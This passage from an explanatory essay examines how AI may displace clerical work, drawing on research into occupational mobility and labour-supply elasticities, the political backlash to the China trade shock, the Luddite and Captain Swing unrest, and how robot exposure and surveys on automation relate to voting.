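A bookkeeping clerk could most easily become a payroll clerk, a billing clerk or an office administrator, but AI can do much of the work in those jobs as well. Fan (2025), in *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, shows that new technologies tend to affect groups of occupations that use similar skills, so workers' easiest moves lead to jobs under the same threat.

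Fan scored 306 occupations on cognitive, manual and interpersonal skills, then had ChatGPT rate the extent to which automation and AI could do 19,200 work tasks. The tasks automation could do were concentrated in manual occupations, and those AI could do were concentrated in cognitive ones. Fan estimated how readily workers move to other work from changes in pay and employment between 1980 and 2010.

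In a standard model that treats all moves between occupations as equally easy, a 1 percent rise in one occupation's pay relative to another's raises its relative employment by about 3 percent (an elasticity of 3.12). When Fan allowed for differences in skill, the elasticity was 4.8 between cognitive occupations but only 1.10 between occupations that use different kinds of skill. A clerk can switch fairly easily to other desk work, but moving to construction or care work is much harder.

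As a result, changing occupations recovers only about 20 percent of the wages that workers lose to the new technology, compared with about 30 percent in the standard model. If AI cut pay in a group of clerical jobs by $5,000 a year, changing occupations would recover about $1,000 of that on average. Fan also simulated AI reaching the scale of past automation by 2030. In that case, employment shifts at first absorb less than a third of the change in demand for workers, and pay falls sharply.

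These numbers depend on ChatGPT's ratings and on moves that workers made decades ago, when retraining was different. AI could also make it easier to learn a new job and so raise mobility. But the central point depends only on the plausible claim that AI affects most desk work at once. If so, the reassuring half of the Brookings study is also weaker. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from isolated job losses, such as one closure while similar jobs nearby remain, and that their scores may mean less if related occupations decline together.

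### Why health care and teaching take few newcomers

Moving to another occupation also depends on how easily people can enter it. Labour-supply elasticity measures how readily workers move into or out of an occupation when its pay changes. Böhm, Etheridge and Irastorza-Fadrique (2025), in *The Impact of Labour Demand Shocks When Occupational Labour Supplies Are Heterogeneous*, estimated it for German occupations using records of workers' careers since 1975. Their formula for an occupation j is:

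labour-supply elasticity of j = θ × [sum over all occupations i of τᵢ × πᵢⱼ × (1 − πᵢⱼ)] ÷ τⱼ

Here πᵢⱼ is the share of workers starting in occupation i who end up in j, τᵢ is the share of all workers who start in i, and θ measures how strongly workers respond to pay in general. The formula includes people who stay in the same occupation. If 2 percent of an occupation's workers leave in a given period and the same number arrive from many other occupations, the elasticity is about 0.04 × θ. If 10 percent leave and the same number arrive, it is about 0.19 × θ, nearly five times as high. So occupations that few people enter or leave in normal times also gain few workers when their pay rises.

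Böhm and colleagues found that the elasticity tends to be lower in occupations with more licensing and other restrictions on entry. They then projected the effects of new technology after 2022, using experts' assessments of which tasks it could replace. Employment grows in information technology and construction, while the main effect in health care and education is higher pay. Pay falls in some occupations, including accounting and auditing. All these changes are relative to other occupations, and the projection assumes that technology shifts demand towards health, education and IT.

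German employers rely heavily on formal vocational qualifications, so the barriers to moving to other work may be lower in the United States. But American nurses and public-school teachers also need licences, and the health jobs that are easy to enter pay less than the clerical jobs at risk. The pay figures below are Bureau of Labor Statistics national averages for May 2025.

| Occupation | Mean annual pay | What a newcomer usually needs |
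|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping clerk | $53,560 | (at risk) |
| Customer service representative | $46,590 | (at risk) |
| Data entry keyer | $43,310 | (at risk) |
| Home health or personal care aide | $36,120 | Short training |
| Medical assistant | $46,120 | Often a certificate |
| Licensed practical nurse | $67,050 | About a year of training and a licence |
| Registered nurse | $101,420 | A nursing degree and a licence |

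Becoming a home health aide cuts a bookkeeping clerk's pay by about a third and a customer service representative's by more than a fifth. Nursing pays far more, but a 55-year-old would have few working years left to recover the cost of a degree. Medical assisting looks like the best compromise for many customer service workers, with nearly the same pay. But the country has only about 818,000 medical assistants, so the occupation could not absorb many of the 2.6 million customer service representatives.

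### Two different elasticities

Labour-supply elasticity describes how workers respond to changes in pay, while the price elasticity of demand describes how customers respond to changes in price. An occupation can be low on one without being low on the other. Demand for bookkeeping probably responds little to price, but bookkeeping clerks need no licence, which makes the job easier to enter. Nursing has strict entry rules regardless of how much more care patients and insurers would buy if it became cheaper. Schoolteaching is probably low on both.

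When capped demand leaves firms needing fewer workers, the split between lost jobs and lower pay depends on how readily workers leave when pay falls, which economists call the elasticity of labour supply. Suppose that, at current pay, AI cuts the number of clerks firms want by 10 percent, and that firms would hire 1 percent more clerks for each 1 percent cut in pay. If 4 percent of clerks would leave for each 1 percent cut in pay (an elasticity of 4), pay falls by 2 percent and employment by 8 percent. If only 0.5 percent would leave, because most have nowhere better to go, pay falls by 6.7 percent and employment by 3.3 percent.

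The second case looks milder in employment figures but is worse for the people who stay. It fits Fan's finding that 20 to 50 percent of a fall in demand for an occupation shows up as lower pay, and that this share is highest where workers can't easily leave.

### Call centres abroad

American companies have sent much of their customer service work overseas, so some of the people most exposed to capped demand live outside the United States. The Philippines depends on this work more than any large American state does. Its outsourcing industry employed about 1.8 million people in 2024, according to the industry's trade association, or nearly 4 percent of the country's workers. Customer service representatives hold 1.7 percent of American jobs. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the Philippine industry also does accounting, medical records and software work, but call centres are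 its largest part. The call centres are concentrated around Manila and Cebu, so job losses could be more geographically concentrated than in the United States.

India's technology and outsourcing industry is larger, with more than 5 million workers, but most work in software and IT services. Its risk therefore resembles both San Jose's and San Antonio's. If demand for software is elastic, Indian engineers could gain work while call-centre agents there lose it.

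Lower wages give workers abroad some protection, because a company saves less by replacing a call-center agent in Manila than one in Phoenix, but that protection may not last. The work that companies sent abroad is often the most scripted and so easier to automate, and software that handles calls for a small fraction of an American wage may also cost less than a Philippine worker.

When an American company replaces American call-center agents, at least some of the savings reach American customers, shareholders or other workers, who may spend the money near home. If it replaces agents in Cebu, nearly all the savings stay in the United States, while the lost wages would have been spent in the Philippines. The agents who lose their jobs can't vote in the country that regulates the company, and the Philippine government has little influence over the company or the AI developer.

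## What did the loss of jobs to Chinese imports do to local politics?

American districts that lost factory jobs to Chinese imports became more likely to elect Republicans, especially very conservative ones. Their members of Congress voted for more protection against trade, and in 2018 the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods. The tariffs did not bring the jobs back, but they won votes for President Trump, who had imposed them.

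Few backlashes against job losses are as well documented as the one against Chinese imports. US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, in 2007 dollars, and grew faster after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The imports hurt some places far more than others, so economists could compare the places.

### How economists measured the shock

The standard method comes from Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*. They divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local labour market. Nobody records which American workers lose a sale when a Chinese chair arrives, so they assigned the growth in imports to places according to what each place made:

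exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (zone's share of US jobs in the industry × growth in US imports from China in that industry) ÷ all workers in the zone

Suppose a zone has 10,000 workers, including 1 percent of the country's furniture workers. If furniture imports from China grow by $5 billion, the formula assigns $50 million of that growth to the zone, or $5,000 per worker. It assigns none of the growth to a zone that makes no furniture.

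Imports can also grow because Americans want to buy more, and American factories may then be hiring too, which hides the harm from Chinese competition. To isolate the growth caused by China's increasing strength as a producer, Autor and colleagues predicted the growth of Chinese imports in the United States from their growth in eight other rich countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia. If Chinese furniture starts selling better in all of these countries at once, the most likely cause is a change in China.

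"The China Syndrome" found that each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker over a decade reduced factory employment by about 0.6 percent of the working-age population. In the furniture example, that would be 3 percent. A simple comparison without data from the eight countries gives an effect less than a third as large, as one would expect if American demand were hiding some of the harm.

Some of the job losses attributed to Chinese imports may have been caused by automation, which matters for comparisons with AI. This could have happened if automation weakened the same industries in every rich country and so drew in Chinese goods. Autor and colleagues could not rule this out, but they showed that the zones later hit hardest by Chinese imports had not been losing factory jobs unusually fast in the 1970s and 1980s. Their estimate also held up when they allowed for each zone's share of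 routine jobs.

Their cautious estimate is that Chinese competition eliminated 1.53 million factory jobs between 1990 and 2007, about a fifth of the decline in factory work. It counts only the part of the rise in imports that they attribute to Chinese supply, roughly half of it. Counting the whole rise would double the share. MIT's *Q&A*, an interview with Autor, gives losses by 2011 of 1 million factory jobs and 2.4 million jobs overall. All these totals need an extra assumption, because comparing zones shows only how much worse some places did than others, and some of the lost work could have moved elsewhere in the country.

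### How long the losses lasted

*On the Persistence of the China Shock* (Autor, Dorn and Hanson, 2021) finds that the damage from Chinese imports was still there in 2019, although import competition had levelled off around 2010. Economists had expected workers to move to other industries or towns. Import competition lowered the share of people with factory jobs by about 1.5 percentage points, more than half of the actual fall. Lower overall employment accounted for 86 percent of that loss, so few of the lost factory jobs were replaced by other work. Areas with few college graduates and a narrow range of industries did worst. The country as a whole probably gained from cheaper goods, but a substantial number of areas ended up poorer even after allowing for lower prices.

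Government benefits replaced little of the lost income. Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme meant for these workers, provides retraining and temporary income support to people who lose their jobs to foreign trade. In the 2013 study, disability payments in affected zones rose more than thirty times as much as payments from the programme. Most people who go on disability benefits stay on them until they retire or die, so most of those who took this route left the workforce for good.

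Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2025), in *How the China trade shock impacted U.S. manufacturing workers and labor markets*, used records that follow individual workers and found that the affected areas recovered better than their existing workers did. By 2013, these areas had added enough jobs in shops, clinics, schools and restaurants to replace the lost factory jobs, but their population grew faster and the employment rate stayed low. About two-thirds of the employment growth was in the lowest-paid third of jobs. Most people who took the new jobs were new to the local workforce, and many were young, female, Hispanic or foreign-born. The older factory workers mostly stayed in shrinking factories on weaker pay, and a smaller number stopped working. They became less likely to move away than similar workers elsewhere.

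Factories that stopped hiring young people account for 56 percent of the long-run decline in factory jobs. AI seems to be reducing office employment in the same way so far. The job losses from Chinese imports show that a backlash can follow even when much of the decline comes from employers hiring fewer people. But factories also closed, and those job losses were easier to see.

### Congress voted differently on trade and on nothing else

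*How legislators respond to localized economic shocks* (Feigenbaum and Hall, 2015) used the same measure of exposure to study House votes between 1990 and 2010. Members whose districts suffered more from Chinese competition voted for more protection on trade bills, but their votes on all other bills did not change. The shocks also had no effect on whether incumbents won re-election, whether they faced a primary challenger, or which party held the seat.

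Feigenbaum and Hall argue that incumbents protected themselves by changing their position on the one issue that voters connected with the job losses. The pattern of votes supports this, since the shift was equally large in safe Democratic and safe Republican districts and about twice as large in competitive ones, where members were more likely to lose their seats.

This is the best evidence on whether a local shock leads to narrow or broad regulation, and it suggests narrow regulation. Laid-off workers presumably also cared about unemployment pay and health insurance, yet on average their representatives did not vote differently on those subjects. If members of Congress treated AI the same way, one from a district losing office jobs might support limits on replacing workers with AI but vote as before on everything else, possibly including frontier safety rules, which have little to do with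 office jobs.

### The broader change came through elections

Voters eventually replaced some of these members. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi, 2020) covers television audiences, campaign donations and elections up to 2016. Congressional districts often cut across commuting zones, so the researchers divided the country into pieces where a county and a district overlap. They assigned each piece its commuting zone's exposure to Chinese imports and weighted it by its share of the district's voting-age population.

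The table compares a place more exposed than three-quarters of others with one less exposed than three-quarters. Left-leaning donors are the leftmost third of donors ranked by ideology, and right-leaning donors are the rightmost third.

| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place | Statistical strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5.2 points | Just significant |
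| All campaign donations | 2002–2010 | +18% | Weak |
| Donations from left-leaning donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | Significant |
| Donations from right-leaning donors | 2002–2010 | +23% | Weak |
| Donations from moderate donors | 2002–2010 | +12% | Could be zero |

Donors at both ends of the political spectrum gave more, but Republicans gained the seats. Districts more exposed to Chinese imports were more likely to elect a Republican in every House election from 2010 to 2016, and the gains went to conservative Republicans rather than moderate ones. The Republican share of the vote barely rose, and in some years it fell, but the party gained votes in competitive districts, while Democrats gained them in uncompetitive ones.

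The response also varied with an area's racial makeup. Exposed areas with a white majority became more likely to elect conservative Republicans, while those without a white majority became more likely to elect liberal Democrats. Moderate Democrats lost in both kinds of area. Autor and colleagues warn that dividing the data this finely raises the risk of chance findings, and they call their overall evidence "strong though not definitive".

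In presidential elections, counties more exposed to Chinese imports moved towards the Republican candidate. In a separate note on the 2016 election, the same four economists estimated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania if imports from China had grown half as much and nothing else had changed. The second condition matters a lot, because almost any other change could have tipped an election that close.

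These results look inconsistent with Feigenbaum and Hall, who found no change in which party held affected seats. The results probably differ because their data stop in 2010, when the Republican gains were only starting to appear. I think votes on trade bills protected incumbents only temporarily.

A new member of Congress votes on every subject, not just trade. Replacing a moderate Democrat with a conservative Republican usually adds a vote for less regulation of business, whether or not voters wanted that. Local job losses can therefore lead to more protection against their apparent cause but less regulation in general. For the same reason, job losses from AI may not lead to stricter rules on technology companies.

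Autor and colleagues discuss two explanations for why economic losses would help the right and not the party that offers more welfare spending. Lower tax revenue and more people claiming benefits may make groups compete for public money, with white voters turning to conservatives to defend their share. Or hardship may strengthen people's attachment to a national or ethnic group, which makes nationalist policies more attractive than redistribution. Their data can't fully separate the two explanations.

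### Britain and western Europe

Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig applied the same approach to Europe. They measured each region's exposure from its earlier mix of industries, and used Chinese exports to the United States to isolate the part of the shock that came from China. Across 15 western European countries between 1988 and 2007, districts hit harder by Chinese imports voted more for nationalist and radical-right parties. They also found that in the 2016 Brexit referendum, which Leave won with 51.9 percent, British regions one standard deviation more exposed to Chinese imports had a Leave vote roughly two percentage points higher.

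Voters used the Brexit referendum to protest the loss of jobs to China, even though leaving the European Union would not bring those jobs back. Colantone and Stanig also found that people in affected regions responded to the state of the region as well as to their own circumstances. A backlash can therefore include far more voters than the people who lose jobs.

### What compensation achieved

Yotam Margalit's *Costly Jobs* (2011) used records of American workplaces hit by foreign competition to study how job losses affected votes for the sitting president. Voters punished the president much more for local jobs lost to foreign competition than for jobs lost to other causes. Between 2000 and 2004, they punished him less where the government had approved more of the affected workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance. Places with more approvals may differ in other ways, such as having stronger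 unions, so the programme may not explain the whole difference.

Compensation seems to have affected legislators too. Lake and Millimet (2015), in *An Empirical Analysis of Trade-Related Redistribution*, studied congressional votes on eleven free trade agreements between 2003 and 2011. In the 2014 version of the paper, members were over 3 percentage points more likely to support an agreement for each standard deviation increase in the assistance their constituents could expect. Lake and Millimet call the effect modest.

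The programme was probably too small to show what generous compensation could do. It reached few of the people who lost work, and Congress found it easy to let it lapse in 2022. The Labor Department then stopped approving new groups of workers. A government that wanted to soften a backlash against AI would have to spend far more, and workers would find it harder to prove they qualified. Factory workers could point to rising imports of the product they made, but an office worker would have to show that AI, and not a recession or a reorganisation, had ended the job.

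### Tariffs that won votes without adding jobs

The first Trump administration raised tariffs in 2018 and 2019, about eight years after the growth in import competition had levelled off. To study the results, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Anne Beck compared places by how many of their jobs were in industries that the new tariffs protected and how many were in industries that other countries targeted with retaliatory tariffs.

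The American tariffs had no significant effect on employment in the places they protected. Foreign retaliation reduced employment at first, mainly in farming, and government subsidies made up for only part of that. Consumer prices rose. Still, according to Autor and colleagues, people in protected places became less likely to call themselves Democrats and more likely to vote for Donald Trump in 2020. This combination of political gains and little effect on jobs was strongest in places that Chinese imports had already hurt.

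Voters may have expected the jobs to come later, or they may have valued a president who took their side. In a 2019 poll, 37 percent of Republicans agreed that the tariffs hurt the United States more than China, yet 80 percent supported them, which suggests that not all supporters were misinformed.

If voters reward a measure that doesn't work, politicians have little reason to replace it with one that does. A law that limits AI in offices could stay popular even if it saved few jobs.

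### Do people in these places actually oppose trade?

Surveys often find no more hostility to trade in towns exposed to Chinese imports than elsewhere, which is evidence against the idea that the imports turned those towns against trade. Ansolabehere and Aviña (2025), in *People not Places*, combined about 640,000 survey responses from 2006 to 2023, covering around 300 questions on trade, immigration, international cooperation and the military, with local data on Chinese imports, lost factory jobs, poverty and immigration. Nearly all the associations between local exposure to trade and these opinions were too small to matter. Party and ideology predicted opinions far better. Ansolabehere and Aviña conclude that the backlash reflects a growing divide between the parties on these issues, not a swing in public opinion.

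The survey is large enough that a strong local effect would probably have shown up. The analysis adjusts only for the year of the survey, so it is simpler than the research on votes, but I think it is evidence against the idea that whole towns became protectionist.

One reply is that the average hides the people who changed. Bisbee and Rosendorff (2024), in *Anti-Globalization Sentiment*, argue that imports worry people who would struggle to find another job. They scored each occupation on six kinds of task and calculated the distance between every pair. Then they measured how hard it would be to leave an occupation in a given state:

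difficulty of leaving a job = sum over other occupations of (distance in tasks × the occupation's share of jobs in the state)

A fence builder could become a structural steel worker fairly easily but would need years of training to become a software engineer, so the fence builder's score is higher in a state full of office jobs. Bisbee and Rosendorff made the same calculation for industries. Import competition in a person's industry reduced support for the North American Free Trade Agreement by about 3 percent overall, but by about 10 percentage points among people with few similar jobs to move to. These people also held more isolationist and anti-immigrant views.

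A version of this score for AI would have to leave out similar desk jobs that AI also threatens. Otherwise, office clerks would look fairly secure.

Jones, Menendez and Owen (2026) caution that district-level estimates of the effects of trade add together political effects that offset one another. People moving into affected places could have the same result, because average opinion in 2019 combines the views of older factory workers with those of younger, more diverse newcomers who lost nothing to Chinese imports.

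Job losses may also have changed votes through issues other than trade. James Bisbee found that people living near businesses hit by Chinese competition became more negative about trade. Discussing this finding on a 2019 podcast for the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, Matt Grossmann said trade shocks could matter even if opinions on trade don't drive voters, because the shocks also affect views on culture and race.

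A shift of a few points in competitive districts was enough to change who held the seats, and members of Congress changed their votes on trade bills without waiting for a majority to demand it. What legislators believe will lose them their seats is a better guide to future regulation than the average answer to a survey question.

### Why this backlash was so strong

Job losses from Chinese imports were concentrated in particular places, so House members whose districts lost their main employers could not ignore them. The expected losses of clerical work are spread much more evenly. They could reach more districts, but fewer members would find them impossible to ignore.

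Voters could also blame a foreign country for the lost jobs. Margalit's comparison is the clearest evidence that this matters, because voters reacted more strongly to job losses from foreign competition than to job losses from other causes. But a backlash does not require a foreign rival to blame. European regions that suffered more in the recession after 2008 also moved towards anti-establishment parties, although many of those parties were hostile to the European Union and so offered voters an outside target.

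Finally, politicians already had a way to respond. Trade agreements gave members of Congress regular opportunities to vote for protection, and laws from 1962 and 1974 let a president raise many tariffs without a new vote. Tariffs also apply directly to the foreign goods that people blamed. Governments have no comparable power to charge a firm for each task it gives to AI, so legislators who want to act would first have to agree on what to restrict.

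## Did earlier waves of automation provoke a backlash?

Yes, but in the democratic era voters have rarely directed it at machines. English workers smashed textile and farm machinery in the early nineteenth century, and the government sent soldiers against them. Two centuries later, the spread of industrial robots seems to have increased support for nationalist parties and candidates in Europe and the United States. Those politicians promised to restrict trade and immigration and mostly did not target robots.

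### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers who destroyed machinery and threatened its owners in the name of Ned Ludd, a mythical leader. Their attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire in 1812. People now call anyone who dislikes technology a Luddite, but according to Randall's *Engines of Mischief* (2006), the Nottinghamshire dispute was mainly about pay and custom.

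Most knitters there rented their frames and earned a set price for each piece. Wider frames made flat cloth that could be cut and sewn into cheap stockings. This took less skill, so women and apprentices could do it with little training. Knitters had long used wide frames for other goods without dispute. In early 1811, some knitters removed a part from frames making the cheap stockings, which stopped the work without lasting damage. In March, a crowd broke fifty frames in the village of Arnold. The hosiers, the merchants who ran the trade, then recommended paying knitters the old prices again. This held over the summer but failed when trade got worse.

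A Nottingham magistrate gave a similar account in a February 1812 letter, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*. He wrote that in many places a fifth of the knitters had been out of work, that some hosiers had used this to cut rates, and that the frame-breakers mostly targeted those hosiers. War had closed export markets, and two bad harvests had raised the price of food. In Yorkshire and Lancashire, the machines themselves were more clearly the target, especially shearing frames and steam-powered looms.

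A handbill printed in Manchester in March 1812, signed "An Old Weaver", defended machinery with an early version of the elastic demand argument. Cheaper thread would make cloth cheaper, customers would buy more of it, and both spinners and weavers would have more work. The prediction was right for the cotton industry as a whole, but many of the new jobs went to other people. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, report that children made up about half of textile workers during the 1830s, while hand-loom weavers' incomes fell to bare subsistence.

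The state sided with the machine owners. Parliament had already rejected a minimum wage for weavers in 1808. In February 1812 it made frame-breaking punishable by death, according to History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement*. The government sent about 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to fight Napoleon in the Iberian Peninsula in 1808. In January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men at York and transported others to the colonies (The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*).

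The main wave of attacks ended by December 1812, though isolated ones continued until 1816. The reference publisher EBSCO attributes the decline to both the repression and an improving economy. The knitters won a few months of better pay but no lasting limit on machinery. Few of them could vote, and Frey and colleagues wonder whether the Industrial Revolution could have happened if the knitters had had the vote.

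### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

The largest wave of unrest in English history began in Kent in August 1830, when farm workers started destroying threshing machines. They signed their threats "Captain Swing", another invented leader. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on authorities followed across 45 counties.

Threshing separates grain from its husks. Labourers had done it by hand through the winter, when it provided up to half of their income. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold and a water-powered one about tenfold. The size of the harvest fixes how much grain needs threshing, so threshing is close to a pure case of capped demand. Winter unemployment was 7.6 percent where the machines had spread and 5.5 percent elsewhere.

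Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether the machines caused the riots in *Rage against the Machines*. They used farm surveys and newspaper advertisements, such as notices for the sale of a farm with a thresher, to identify which of 9,674 parishes had machines. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 percent of those without one.

Farmers may have avoided buying machines where they feared trouble, which would hide some of the machines' effect on unrest. Caprettini and Voth therefore also compared parishes by soil. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and far fewer riots. Soil had made no difference to unrest before 1830, so it probably affected the riots through the machines.

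By this method, each extra machine led to more than six extra riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure can't be the effect of a single machine, because the average parish had only 0.3 riots. The records miss most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertisements that mentioned one. Each recorded machine therefore probably represents several unrecorded ones, and the evidence that machines caused riots is much stronger than the estimate of how many riots each one caused.

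The workers' other options also mattered. In the half of parishes closest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the rest. Caprettini and Voth call this result suggestive, but it fits the idea that people protest less when they can leave for other work. Clerical workers today may have fewer alternatives, because AI also threatens the desk jobs they could most easily move to. But Caprettini and Voth stress that the threshers' losses were rapid and regionally concentrated, whereas clerical workers are spread fairly evenly across the country.

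The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities commuted most of them. This time the protests may have achieved something. Caprettini and Voth cite research that links the riots to the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave more men the vote. Their earlier working paper, *Rage Against the Machines*, also found that new technology and patenting spread more slowly for decades in the areas that had rioted. If that is right, the violence slowed mechanisation more than any law did, but the published article leaves the finding out, so it needs more caution.

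### Industrial robots and the 2016 election

Automation caused much less unrest in the twentieth century. Frey and colleagues point out that railway telegraphers, telephone operators and dockworkers all lost jobs to it, but growing factories and better schooling let most American workers move into better-paid jobs. That changed after about 1980, when many people who lost routine jobs ended up in low-paid service work or stopped working.

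Frey and colleagues then asked whether industrial robots had helped Donald Trump in 2016. They gave each commuting zone a score, using a formula much like the one for Chinese imports:

exposure of a zone = sum over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs × growth in robots per 1,000 workers in that industry, 2011–2015)

They compared this score with the change in the Republican share of the two-party vote between 2012 and 2016. Across 3,108 counties, a county at the 75th percentile of exposure moved about 1.3 points further towards Trump than one at the 25th percentile. Adjusting for education, race, manufacturing, Chinese imports and differences between states reduces the gap to about 0.4 points.

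Robots may also have arrived in places that were changing for other reasons. To allow for this, the researchers recalculated exposure using each zone's mix of industries in 1980, which raised the adjusted gap to about 0.9 points. They used this larger estimate to work out what would have happened if robot use had grown more slowly.

| Growth in robot exposure | Michigan | Wisconsin | Pennsylvania | Electoral votes, Trump to Clinton |
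|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Trump by 0.22 | Trump by 0.76 | Trump by 0.72 | 306 to 232 |
| 10% lower | Clinton by 0.20 | Trump by 0.66 | Trump by 0.64 | 290 to 248 |
| 75% lower | Clinton by 2.92 | Clinton by 0.05 | Trump by 0.15 | 280 to 258 |
| 95% lower | Clinton by 3.75 | Clinton by 0.26 | Clinton by 0.01 | 260 to 278 |

Clinton wins the election only in the last row, and only because Pennsylvania switches to her by a few hundred votes. With the smaller estimate of 0.4 points, Michigan alone would have switched, and Trump would still have won.

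The larger estimate could also be distorted by anything else that happened to the car industry in those years, because it replaces the old mix of industries but keeps American robot use. A second version based on robot use in ten European countries avoids this problem, but with all the adjustments it is too imprecise to show anything. There is fairly good evidence that places with more robots moved towards Trump, but only weak evidence that robots decided the election. The similar calculation for Chinese imports flips the same three states, which mainly shows how close they were.

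### Europe, and the people who gained

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in western Europe. They estimated each person's exposure to automation from the job that person would probably have held before robots spread, how easily machines could do that job, and how fast the country was adopting robots. They didn't rely on current jobs because automation may already have pushed some people out of factories. According to The World's *The Italian job* (2022), exposure to automation raised the probability of voting for a radical-right party by 2.8 percentage points, a large increase relative to the baseline of 4.8 percent.

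Automation also benefits some voters. *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss* (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024) describes a British study covering 1997 to 2017 in which new technology helped workers with middle and high levels of education, who became more likely to vote and to support the governing party. In Germany, regions that adopted more robots or computers lost routine jobs but gained service jobs, whose holders tend to support mainstream parties. Researchers who studied those regions concluded that this effect outweighed any backlash.

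Robots may also have changed politics by weakening unions. Carlos Felipe Balcazar argues in *Unions and robots* that robots affected politics mainly through lower union membership rather than unemployment. Unions organise campaigns and donate to candidates, so when a factory loses union members, a party can lose local support even if those workers soon find other jobs. This would apply less to AI in private offices, where few clerks belong to a union.

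### Why voters turned against foreigners

Most Americans supported limits on automation when pollsters asked, but few raised the subject themselves. In a 2017 Pew survey that Frey and colleagues cite, 58 percent said there should be limits on how many jobs businesses can replace with machines, even if the machines are better and cheaper. In the 2016 American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters, only three of 3,650 answers about the country's most important problem mentioned automation or technology.

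In the same survey, workers whose occupations were at higher risk of automation were more likely to oppose free trade agreements and to want less immigration, even after adjusting for education, income, party and nationalism. This also held among people such as teachers and restaurant servers, who have little to fear from imports, so the direct effects of trade can't easily explain it. Anxiety about automation may have turned into opposition to trade and immigration, but the pattern is a correlation, and people in at-risk jobs may differ in ways that the survey did not measure.

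One interpretation is that these workers blame the wrong cause. Politicians can blame immigrants or foreign factories and offer a wall or a tariff as a remedy. It is harder to campaign against a technology that most people like and expect to benefit from. People also tend to think automation will affect other people's jobs. In a 2016 Pew survey, two-thirds of Americans expected machines to do much of today's human work within fifty years, but four-fifths thought their own job would still exist.

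The political scientist Baobao Zhang ran three experiments to test whether correcting people's beliefs about the cause of job losses would change their views on trade and immigration. People who read evidence that automation was the greater threat to jobs kept their views, according to Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019). Zhang concluded that economic anxiety might not be the main reason for supporting Trump, and that hostility to outsiders might matter more. Another possible explanation is that a short text in a survey can't undo years of political messages.

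Wu (2023), in *Restrict foreigners, not robots*, suggests that American voters understand the threat automation poses to jobs but choose a different remedy. Although they worry that technology will displace workers, they think well of it in general, so they favor reducing competition from foreigners to help domestic workers without giving up the machines.

*Why Populists Neglect Automation* (Chaudoin and Mangini, 2021) adds national pride as a reason why populists attack trade more than automation. By April 2020, Trump had mentioned trade or tariffs in at least 528 tweets, and automation, robots or technology in 29. Chaudoin and Mangini argue that nationalist voters want their country to be self-sufficient and strong in exports. Tariffs fit that aim, but restricting automation would hurt an industry in which America leads. Attacking robots would therefore divide these voters, who unite behind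 attacks on imports.

They tested this on 3,154 Americans in autumn 2020. Everyone read an invented news article about layoffs at a General Motors plant in Michigan. Depending on the version, the company had moved the work to another state, moved it abroad, or automated it with technology from American or foreign firms. Participants then rated three government responses from 0 to 100. The table shows how they divided their support among the three in the October round; the September figures differ by less than a point.

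| Cause of the layoffs | Limit automation | Raise tariffs | Raise unemployment benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| American automation | 28.2% | 32.3% | 39.5% |
| Foreign automation | 30.5% | 32.0% | 37.4% |
| Work moved to another state | 29.4% | 32.8% | 37.7% |
| Work moved abroad | 29.8% | 33.8% | 36.4% |

Participants put the least weight on limiting automation, and the most on helping the unemployed, when the technology was American. The weight on limits was 2.3 points higher when it was foreign. The differences are statistically significant but small, and only 63 percent of participants could correctly name the cause of the layoffs afterwards. The results also come from a draft paper and concern a car factory, which may not be a good guide to offices. If they carry over, voters would be more willing to restrict Chinese AI than American AI.

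### What makes automation seem fair

Most experiments of this period told people only about lost jobs, but Magistro and colleagues also described the benefits. They surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States about a firm that adopts new computer technology. One group read only about job and wage losses. Another read about some job losses, some job gains and possibly lower prices. The rest took part in a conjoint experiment, which showed them tables of randomly varied changes in prices, jobs and wages.

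People who read about benefits as well as drawbacks thought the firm's decision was fairer. Vague information had a larger effect than exact numbers, perhaps because people imagined bigger gains than the tables showed. In the conjoint experiment, prices mattered most. People were much more likely to call automation fair if it cut the price of the product by 20 or 50 percent. They were also more likely to call it fair if fewer jobs were lost, and less likely if wages were cut.

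This finding matters where demand is capped, because automation that eliminates jobs there still saves customers money, which could make the losses seem more acceptable. But customers have to notice the saving, and few people buying a house would notice that the builder's bookkeeping had become cheaper. Back-office automation may therefore cause visible job losses without noticeable savings, the benefit that people weigh most heavily.

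None of the information changed which policies people wanted. All three groups preferred retraining, and restrictions on trade and skilled immigration were the least popular. This is consistent with the election results, because a radical-right party can gain a few percent of voters while most people in the same country prefer retraining.

Political messages may have more influence than neutral facts. Magistro and colleagues cite an experiment by Karen Jeffrey in which a politically charged account of automation made people more likely to see the resulting inequality as unfair, which increased support for redistribution. They also cite Borwein and co-authors (2024), who find that people harmed by new technology tend to vote against the political establishment, and that whether they move left or right depends on how they understand the threat. This leaves room for candidates who promise to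 protect workers from technology, though they would be competing with others who blame the same losses on immigration or trade.

### Why AI might be different

All this evidence predates the spread of generative AI, and much of it concerns factories. The reaction to AI could differ for at least three reasons, but each is a hypothesis.

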